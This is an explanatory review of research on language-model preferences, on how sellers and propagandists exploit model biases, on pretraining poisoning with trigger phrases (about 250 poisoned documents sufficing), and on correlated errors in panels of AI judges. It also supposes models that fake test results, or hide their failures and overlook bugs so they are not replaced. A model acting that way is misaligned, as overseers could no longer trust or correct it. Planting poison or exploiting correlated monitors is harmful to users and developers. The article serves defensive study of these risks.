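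*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 longer dilemmas written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one, an AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing it would halt trials that are helping terminally ill patients. Each option upholds some of 16 values, so every choice counts as a win for some values over others. The researchers used these wins to rank the values with the Elo system from chess. They also used 1,200 questions to ask GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two values they put first.

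The ranking of values from direct questions and the ranking from dilemmas had a correlation of −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. With only 16 values, a rank correlation has to be beyond about ±0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so these figures suggest that the rankings are unrelated rather than reversed. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas. The choices in dilemmas were also more consistent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude scored 0.762 across settings such as healthcare and education, and 0.550 across wordings of the direct question.

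Chiu and colleagues then asked whether values predict risky behaviour. For each value they calculated a relative risk:

P(risky action | value supports it) / P(risky action | value doesn't support it).

It was 0.22 for power-seeking with truthfulness, 2.89 for power-seeking with creativity, and 1.98 for violating privacy with care. Some of this follows from the labelling, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the values and the risks to each action, and it would rarely label a deceptive action as truthful. A comparison with HarmBench, a separate test of whether models assist with crimes and other harmful requests, is more informative. Across 28 models, those whose choices favoured privacy tended to behave more safely on HarmBench (a correlation of 0.51), while those whose choices favoured care tended to behave less safely (−0.48). Choices in dilemmas can therefore predict some other behaviour,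 although safety training could have influenced both.

The format of the questions changes these results considerably. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reused the dilemmas with 24 models and allowed the answers "Equal Preference" and "Depends". When only the direct questions allowed these neutral answers, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Neutral answers didn't count, so the ranking from these questions now reflected only pairs on which the model took a side. When the dilemmas allowed neutral answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive choices remained.

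People's stated values also predict their choices poorly. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten frontier models and 55 people a values questionnaire and scenarios drawn from requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.3 for the models and 0.4 for the people. A weak correlation therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks values, because the same reasoning would imply that the people lack them too.

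### An agent with letters to read

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three Claude models act on their preferences in a simple virtual environment. They first asked each model what it would like to talk about. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness, while Sonnet 3.7 more often named AI and creativity. Each model then explored four rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model.

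In some sessions, entering a room cost coins after the first four letters: 20 for the favourite room, 2 for the critical one and 10 for the others. In others, entering earned coins, with 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the critical one. The researchers ran ten sessions for each model and condition. The table gives the share of letters that came from the favourite room, where 25% would mean no preference:

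| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

Without coins, the stated interests of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but not Sonnet 3.7, predicted what the models read. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. This is doubtful because the agents had 200 coins, enough for ten visits to the favourite room, and could read several letters per visit. The researchers also did not tell the agents what the coins were for. In the sessions with rewards, models could earn coins by walking in and out without reading anything, and Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 in ten minutes. The sessions with coins may have measured how readily a model pursues a high score more than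 how much it likes a topic.

### Working for a preferred outcome

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities work as incentives. Each of their seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promises.

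| First text compared with second | First text's win rate | Clear improvement, out of 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| preferred outcome, less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| urged to do well, not urged | 76.8% | 25 |
| "world-class" writer, "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| harmful cause, no cause | 40.5% | – |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so preferred outcomes had at most a small effect on average. The second row shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it.

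The experiment covered a limited range of outcomes. In three of its four lists, even the bottom third consisted of lives saved, so models had little reason to write badly for those outcomes. They did write worse texts for harmful causes, so they can respond to what their work will fund. Zhou and Ackerman chose these causes because post-training had probably taught models to avoid them.

Other kinds of behavior seem to follow preferences more closely. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' advice on donations and their refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the money. Unlike writing a better paragraph, advising, refusing and giving up all involve choosing between options,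 much like answering the original questionnaire.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences from standard one-off choices with those inferred from strategic games with payoffs, and found another gap. Every model put a high weight on the environment in the one-off choices and much less weight on it in the games. The weight on the partner's payoff was also lower in the games.

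### Why words and conduct differ

One explanation is that the model has no stable preference, so its answer depends on the format of the question. Tagliabue and Dung found support for this with a 42-statement well-being questionnaire, scored from 42 to 294. Opus 4's average rose from 178 to 204 when the prompt asked for the answer in a code block. When Mahajan and colleagues asked models directly, every model gave neutral answers at least 48% of the time. But this explanation can't hold for all preferences, since Claude's choices in dilemmas were fairly consistent across settings, and Opus 4 kept returning to the same topics.

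Training can also prevent a model from stating a preference. Tagliabue and Dung found that most other commercial models declined their questions up to 80–100% of the time, and attribute this to training that discourages talk of an AI's feelings. If a model was trained to deny or claim preferences, its doing so is poor evidence of whether it has them. If this explanation is right, models should evade questions about their preferences but still act consistently, which roughly fits the dilemmas. It doesn't fit Zhou and Ackerman's result, because their models stated preferences readily but then didn't work to satisfy them.

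Instructions and other cues may override a preference that would otherwise guide behaviour. An assistant trained to do every task well should write the same essay whatever the sponsor funds, and users would want it to. Sonnet 4's reading also fits this explanation, since its clear preference nearly vanished once coins appeared. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that web agents' decisions followed the values in their prompts but were also affected by what stood out on the page.

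But instructions don't always determine what a model chooses. When Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions, its choices rarely moved closer to the ranking, and in the Claude models the match got worse. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which used 4,941 scenarios, found that explicit reasoning didn't close the gap between models' stated values and the dialogue they wrote. Different models and tasks probably need different explanations. Sonnet 3.7, for example, showed no preference even without coins, so it may not have had a preference to override.

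### Measuring preferences within the task

Because of these mismatches, it is safer to infer a preference from the kind of decision one wants to predict. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers preferences from models' choices under uncertainty, and reports that these inferred preferences describe the models' later actions substantially better than stated ones.

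In the example of the student at risk of dropping out, failing to help was ten times as bad as giving unnecessary support, so the threshold for offering support was a risk of 9%. If a model states that ratio but offers support only when the risk is at least 30%, its choices imply a ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Its stated ratio would then predict the wrong action for every student whose risk is between 9% and 30%.

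## How can others exploit a model's predictable errors and preferences?

Anyone who can predict a model's decisions can try to profit from them. Suppose a company lets a model buy used laptops, and a seller offers one worth $500 for $530. One model values the laptop at $450 or $550, with equal probability each time someone asks, so it buys half the time. Another always values it at $550 because the listing contains the phrase "executive edition", so it buys every time.

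Random errors also cost money when the other side sets the price. A seller who can ask three times has an 88% chance of selling to the first model. The company can cut the chance of a bad purchase to below 1% by averaging 25 of that model's valuations. Averaging doesn't help with the second model, because all 25 valuations contain the same error. The seller can also look for that error in advance from a private account, then exploit it at every company that uses the same model.

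### Money pumps

Preference cycles are the classic example of an exploitable pattern. Suppose a model prefers a bicycle to a kayak, a tent to the bicycle, and the kayak to the tent. It starts with the kayak, and a trader offers the bicycle for the kayak and $1, then the tent for the bicycle and $1, then the kayak for the tent and $1. The model accepts all three trades because each gives it something it prefers. It now has the same kayak and $3 less, and the trader can start again. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster warn that a trader could use such a "money pump" to take wealth from whoever delegated the decisions to the model.

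Philosophers and economists have used the argument since the 1950s to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. An agent with such preferences can be exploited even if it sees the loss coming and refuses the first trade. Suppose the trader instead announces that he will offer the tent for the kayak and, if the model refuses, the bicycle for the kayak. For $1, he will leave without making either offer. The model can predict that if it refused the tent, it would accept the bicycle. It prefers the tent to the bicycle, so it would take the tent. But it prefers the kayak to the tent, so it pays $1 to make him leave, although it could have kept the kayak for nothing by refusing both offers.

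An agent could instead follow a fixed rule, such as never paying to get back something it has just given up. Defenders of the argument reply that this agent no longer acts on its cyclic preferences, as they recommended. This reply hardly matters to a company, because it can build the rule into its purchasing software without changing the model.

Another objection is that the options may differ each time. Having a kayak after turning down a tent could be a different outcome from having a kayak after turning down a bicycle, in which case the preferences don't form a cycle. Distinguishing outcomes this way is sometimes reasonable, but if every change of context creates a new outcome, no choices could ever count as inconsistent.

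### Why cycles are a small risk

Cycles were rare in the tests by Mazeika and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster. A low rate isn't fully reassuring, because a trader needs only one cycle to exploit a model. The 500 outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues' list form 20.7 million sets of three, so GPT-4o's rate of about 2.5% would mean about 500,000 cycles.

A better reason not to worry much is that even a small fee could reverse one of the model's choices and break the cycle. A money pump works only if the model values each exchange at more than the fee, and most cycles probably involve options that the model finds almost equally good. The trader also has to repeat the trades many times to earn much, which leaves an obvious trail in the accounts. Both studies inferred cycles from separate questions, so neither shows whether a model would keep paying.

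A bias towards whichever option comes first can create a money pump with only two goods. Suppose a model has the kayak and values it and the bicycle equally, but being listed first is worth $5 to it. The trader lists the bicycle first, and the model gives him the kayak and $1 for it. He then lists the kayak first, and the model gives him the bicycle and $1 to get the kayak back. A test that averages over both orders would find no cycle.

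### Choosing the order and adding a decoy

Sellers usually control how they present their products, so they can exploit a model's position bias in a single sale. Six of the seven open models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* favoured the first option to some degree, and position often decided the choice between two nearly equal portfolios. A comparison site could therefore list first whichever product pays it the higher commission.

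Sellers can also add an option that nobody should want. In the same tests, a clearly worse third portfolio changed the odds between the first two by a factor of about three for the Claude models. Suppose a seller earns $10 on a basic plan and $40 on a premium one, and a decoy shifts the odds by that factor towards the premium plan:

| Odds in favour of the basic plan | Average profit without the decoy | With the decoy |
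|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | $20.00 | $28.00 |
| 20 to 1 | $11.43 | $13.91 |

The published index measures only the size of the shift, so a seller would have to experiment to find a decoy that shifts choices toward its own product. Models with a severe position bias also tended to be the most sensitive to irrelevant options. Gemma 4, for example, scored worst on both tests.

Such effects change a model's choice only when it is close to indifferent, so the buyer loses little as measured by the model's ranking. But competing sellers lose customers, and the buyer may have a much stronger preference between the options than the model does. The format of an offer can also affect the model's choice. For example, someone selling a risky fund would benefit from using the compact list format that made Llama 3.1 8B almost risk-neutral.

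A buyer can correct for position by asking in both orders. Let Δu be the model's score for option A minus its score for option B, and Δu′ the same difference after the two products swap places. The corrected difference is

Δz = ½(Δu − Δu′).

If first place adds 0.8 to a product's score and the second product is better by 0.3, Δu is 0.5 in the original order and Δu′ is 1.1 after the swap. Half of Δu − Δu′ is −0.3, so the model prefers the second product, although it chose "A" both times. Asking in both orders doubles the number of queries and doesn't remove the effect of a decoy. To remove that effect, the buyer has to delete clearly worse options before the model sees them.

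The portfolio tests had no seller trying to profit, so evidence from real negotiations and markets would be more informative. A related problem is that people who delegate decisions to a model can't specify their preferences for every situation in advance. Buchanan and Foster cite an experiment in which Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that this limitation has real consequences. If many buyers use the same model, its default attitudes could also affect the whole market.

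### Planting errors in the training text

An opponent can also try to create errors by planting text in the training data. Accidental corruption becomes repeatable only if many copies happen to contain the same mistake, but an opponent can plant the same mistake many times. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted text, known as poison, still affects a model after post-training in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2025). They trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then applied instruction tuning and preference training with clean data.

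Three of the four planted behaviours needed a trigger, a phrase that activates the behaviour when it appears in a prompt:

| Planted behaviour | Trigger needed | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| produce gibberish | yes | up to 100% of replies |
| reveal the text of the prompt | yes | more leakage than from a handcrafted attack, except in the smallest model |
| comply with harmful requests | yes | no measurable increase |
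| favour a certain product or false fact | no | consistent shift towards the planted answer |

The models poisoned to produce gibberish were indistinguishable from clean ones without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. Gibberish also persisted when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The models had not learned to give coherent harmful answers even before safety training, perhaps because they were trained on only about 5% of the data in a full run. The failure with harmful requests therefore doesn't show that safety training removed the behaviour.

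The false facts may be the most worrying result, because they can affect any user who asks about the topic. One 7-billion-parameter model generated the claim that Texas is smaller than California, with invented areas for both.

### From a percentage to a count

A modern corpus can have a trillion tokens, and even 0.1% of that is a billion. If attackers need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, larger models are safer because they train on more data. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test this, since they trained every model on the same number of tokens.

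Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of data as well. They trained 72 models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that linked a trigger to gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

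The table compares the two theories, taking the smallest model's 250 documents as the starting point. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the experiments:

| Training tokens | Documents needed if the percentage matters | Documents needed if the count matters | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 250 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion | about 5,400 | 250 | 0.00016% |
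| 10 trillion | about 208,000 | 250 | 0.000004% |

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, larger training sets help the attacker, who needs no more documents but has more places to put them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples it took.

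A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. A model that matches the frequencies in its training text bases its prediction after the trigger on what followed the trigger in training, and nearly all of that is poison, however large the rest of the corpus is. The model only needs enough examples to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the greater amount of clean text.

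By this reasoning, an opinion about a well-known company should be harder to plant, because it has to compete with everything else written about that company. On an obscure subject, a few documents could be enough. Damage to a model's general quality also seems to depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that perplexity on clean text rises approximately as a power of the share of poisoned tokens.

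### What remains untested

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the pre-training attacks survive realistic post-training. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack survived post-training, but in models of at most 7 billion parameters. When Souly and colleagues continued pre-training on clean text, the language switch gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Nobody knows yet whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for much larger models, or for complex behaviour such as harmful actions by an agent.

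Planted opinions may be less durable than planted gibberish. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences between three pairs of companies or brands, such as Boeing and Airbus. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer favouring the planted choice. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the increases over a clean model, in percentage points, were:

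| Parameters | Base model | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Graf and colleagues used 20 test questions for each pair, so 2.6 points is only one or two answers out of 60 and could easily be due to chance. Their result seems to conflict with that of Zhang and colleagues, who found lasting shifts in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the two studies used different instruction data, and Graf and colleagues tested far fewer comparisons. Tice and colleagues' favourable stories about AI also kept much of their effect, but those stories made up about 1% of the tokens. How much of an effect survives probably depends on whether the later training covers the same subject.

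Planted text also has to reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders add to ordinary web pages would do so. About 3.4% of the pages they sampled had public comments, 71.9% of simulated additions survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Together, these rates give a 0.13% chance per page, so getting 250 documents into the corpus would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages. The estimate comes from simulations with one open filtering system, and companies' own filters may be stricter or looser.

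Anthropic, whose researchers took part in Souly and colleagues' study, thinks attackers would find it harder to get access to the training data than to produce enough poisoned documents. It also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the text first and the developer can inspect both the data and the finished model afterwards. That advantage is useful only if developers can find 250 documents among billions.

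### Have propaganda sites changed chatbots' answers?

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots through published text is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that the network was probably aimed mainly at AI systems rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

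A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support a false claim.

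The two rates aren't directly comparable. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. They acknowledge that their own study has limits too. Only five of its questions came from NewsGuard, and three others concerned claims that major news outlets had already debunked, which probably lowered the rate. Repeated answers to the same question also tended to agree, so the 416 answers contain much less information than answers to 416 separate questions would.

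Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Pravda was cited in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia, but not in answers to any of the three widely covered questions. They argue that successful grooming would have affected a wider range of questions.

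This argument is weaker than it looks, because planted text should have the most influence on topics where there is little other text. Grooming and data voids could therefore produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network translates pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't seem to target voids. But a network that publishes millions of articles on all kinds of topics will fill some voids without targeting them.

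### Training or live search?

A chatbot can repeat a false claim because the claim was in its training text or because a web search has just returned it. All four chatbots in Alyukov and colleagues' study were connected to search engines and had to list their sources. The Pravda links therefore most likely came from live search, and are weak evidence that the Pravda network changed the models themselves. Sadeghi and Blachez similarly describe the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", although they also mention web crawlers.

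Most of the false confirmations didn't cite the network. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 and never linked to a Pravda site. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites or guessed "yes". The audit doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't rule out an effect of training.

State-backed text is common enough in some training data to have an effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media in FineWeb, a large open collection of web text. In several languages with little text online, state media made up a substantial share of the web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. This is far above the 0.1% in the poisoning experiments, though those experiments used documents designed to change a model's answers, not ordinary news reports.

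Propaganda can also skew a corpus when nobody is targeting AI. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) points out that Russian law suppresses views that contradict the state's, so Russian web text on those subjects mostly repeats the official position. The model's developers therefore filtered their Russian data by topic. They believe they were the first to filter state propaganda from a language model's training data this way.

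Researchers could separate the two effects by asking the same model the same questions with search on and off. With search off, they could compare claims that the network published before the model's training cutoff with similar claims that it published later. If the model confirmed the earlier claims more often, it probably learned them in training, especially if it didn't do the same with equally obscure false claims that nobody had published. Developers need to know which effect is responsible because they can remove a site from search results within a day, but an error in the model's weights remains until they retrain the model.

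## When should a model's errors be treated as adversarial?

A seller or a propagandist has to find a model's errors before exploiting them, but a model with a goal of its own could make errors wherever they served that goal. Developers have to decide whether to guard against this, because a safeguard that works well against random mistakes can fail completely against mistakes chosen to serve a goal.

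### Eleven judges

Developers increasingly use language models to check the work of other models. Suppose that eleven of them vote on whether a proposed action is safe, and that each is wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least six judges err in the same case. The probability of this is

Σ C(11, k) · 0.3^k · 0.7^(11 − k) = 0.078, summed from k = 6 to 11,

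where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. Voting has therefore cut the error rate from 30% to about 8%. If the judges all share the same bias instead, they err in the same cases, and the majority is wrong 30% of the time, just like a single judge.

Errors are adversarial if they fall where they do the most harm, as if an opponent had placed them. The eleven judges make an average of 3.3 errors per case, and six errors are enough to overturn a verdict. An opponent who could distribute the errors freely could therefore make the majority wrong in up to 3.3/6, or 55%, of cases. Far fewer wrong verdicts could still do serious harm. If one action in 100 is dangerous, the judges could approve every dangerous action and still be wrong only 30% of the time overall.

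A designer can plan for adversarial errors without believing there is an opponent. Engineers calculate whether a bridge can carry the worst possible arrangement of lorries, even though they don't expect drivers to create it deliberately.

### Wrong about one number

A low error rate can hide a serious failure even if nobody intends it. Paul Christiano, in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016), gives the example of an AI that has to say whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, a trainer asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and rewards the original answer if all three are consistent. The trainer then picks one half, splits it again and continues until one number is left. A person checks by hand whether that number is prime.

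If the AI never makes an error that reduces its reward, all its answers must be right. It is right about single numbers, so a consistent answer about two neighbouring numbers is also right, and so on up to 8,000.

Now suppose that the AI wrongly believes that 1 is prime. There are 550 primes up to 4,000 and 457 between 4,001 and 8,000, for an odd total of 1,007. The AI counts 551 in the first half, so it answers "odd" for each half and "even" for the total. These answers pass the check because two odd numbers add up to an even one. The final answer is always wrong, but the trainer has only a 1 in 8,000 chance of reaching the number 1 and discovering why. Of the roughly 16,000 questions the procedure could ask, the AI gets about 14 wrong, or less than 0.1%.

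Learning theory can often guarantee a limit on the total number of mistakes a system will make. Christiano points out that this limit applies only to mistakes that reduce the system's reward. If a person reviews a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake corresponds to about 100 bad decisions. A model released with fixed weights doesn't learn from feedback, so the guarantee no longer applies.

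Christiano considers three responses. Developers could abandon supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples or ratings that people supply. He thinks this would be a massive handicap, because supervised learning works so well in practice. Developers could instead try to understand supervised learning well enough to control where the errors fall, but he isn't sure this is possible. He prefers the third response, which is to build systems that still work when a few errors fall in the worst places. In the prime example, the trainer would need a way to direct checks towards the numbers most likely to be surprising.

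Planning for the worst placement of errors matters most when a single error can change the whole result. The example is unusually fragile in this way, since one wrong number always turns odd into even. If the question were how many primes there are, one wrong number would put the answer off by only one.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Choosing judges from different companies should make their errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong answers were random. Among 349 open models on questions that mostly had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more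 accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on about 81% of four-option questions, mostly because both are right. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. (The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of only their top answers.)

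Goel and colleagues also had models judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A judge can't catch a mistake that it would have made itself. The study shows only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also harming its abilities.

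Later researchers have estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent judges in a panel of n equals n when the correlation ρ between their errors is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1. Adding judges can't raise it above 1/ρ.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates:

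| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Estimates: 30 answers, each from a different model | 0.59 | 1.65 |

The three frontier models were right 91–93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that accuracy the ratio can't go much above 12, even for identical judges.

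Even unanimous votes are weaker evidence than they seem. When Kohli's nine judges all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings.

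*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for people. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with people is only approximate because their figures come from earlier research.

### What an average correlation leaves out

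The effective number doesn't determine how often a majority is wrong. In each row of this table, every one of the eleven judges is wrong 30% of the time:

| How the judges err | Majority wrong | All eleven wrong |
|---|---|---|
| independently | 8% | 0.0002% |
| as one judge in 43% of cases, independently in the rest | 17% | 13% |
| never in easy cases, 60% of the time in hard ones (half of the total) | 38% | 0.2% |
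| always together | 30% | 30% |

The two middle rows have the same error correlation (0.43) and the same effective number (about two). Voting helps in the first but makes things worse in the second, because in a hard case each judge is more likely to be wrong than right.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations between models don't determine how often all of them fail at once. In a test of 67 models, all of them got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. That is 5.2% of the problems, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the pairwise correlations. No method that picks one of the models' answers can solve those 17 problems. The true rate is uncertain because 17 is a small count, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

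In other cases, at least one model answers correctly but the majority vote is wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

Some of this overlap comes from the difficulty of the questions. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) attributes most joint errors among copies of the same model to cases that are hard for every copy. The remainder was specific to the model and grew with accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, as measured by weaker models, the correlation between frontier models on one dataset hardly changed. Overlapping training text could explain the remaining correlation, and Mazeika and colleagues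 suspect it explains why models have similar utilities, but none of these studies isolates that cause.

### Could the model be the opponent?

Models can make the same mistakes without sharing a purpose, and choosing the wrong article of the Colombian civil code serves no obvious goal. Christiano nevertheless describes two ways a learning system could control where its errors occur, and warns that both are outlandish.

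The first case resembles evolution. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a model could score well because it has learned the task or because it wants to survive and has recognised that this requires a high score. Both kinds of model behave identically until survival no longer depends on the score. The second case involves a system that reasons by Bayes' rule and suspects that it is in a simulation. The simulation hypothesis predicts almost the same observations as the hypothesis that the world is real, so evidence hardly counts against it. The system might then act strangely when it expects the simulation to end.

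Christiano argues that a safeguard that tolerates a few badly placed errors would handle both cases. Each strange act would slightly reduce the model's reward, so continued training would gradually favour honest behaviour. This works only if training continues and no single act does irreparable damage.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure whether models fail like consistent opponents. They divided errors into two parts:

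error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that repeats, and variance is the part that changes from attempt to attempt. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, variance made up a larger share of the error as the reasoning got longer or the number of actions increased. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions but tended to fail less consistently on the hardest ones. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged.

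Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. A post called *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the share of a model's error due to variance reveals little about its goals. By that measure, a rock would count as perfectly coherent, and a model with almost no errors could count as very incoherent. The post adds that the paper comes close to assuming that models don't deceive. Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, replied that high variance would still be reassuring, because an unintended goal would then vary across copies of the model and over time.

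This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because different actions can serve one goal. If a saboteur added a different bug to every program, every program would fail, but there would be high variance in which tests failed. High bias is also weak evidence of a goal, since a model that gets the date of a bridge wrong can give the same wrong date every time. The experiments measured how far answers were from the correct one, but a test for goals has to measure the effects of the errors.

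### A test for goal-directed errors

Two earlier ideas suggest such a test. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby proposes checking whether a model's errors are biased towards a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The combined test, which neither source proposes in this form, is whether a model's errors on unrelated tasks favour the same outcome and whether they adapt when someone corrects them.

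Imagine a model that reviews code, compares suppliers and summarises security reports for a company. It overlooks bugs that make it harder to replace, underrates rival products and leaves its own failures out of the summaries. These errors have no wording in common, but they all help to keep the model in use. The company then corrects the summaries. A learned habit would disappear or persist, and a model with a goal might start to hide its failures somewhere else, such as in the code reviews. The predictions differ as follows:

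| Source of the errors | Effect across unrelated tasks | If the consequences are reversed | After one error is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| random noise | no common direction | no change | no change elsewhere |
| inherited bias | follows familiar words and topics | no change | no new route to the same outcome |
| a goal | favours one outcome | errors reverse | errors move to another route |

Errors that change after correction but still favour the same outcome are the sign of a goal. A change in the errors isn't enough by itself to treat them as adversarial, because any system that learns will change when corrected.

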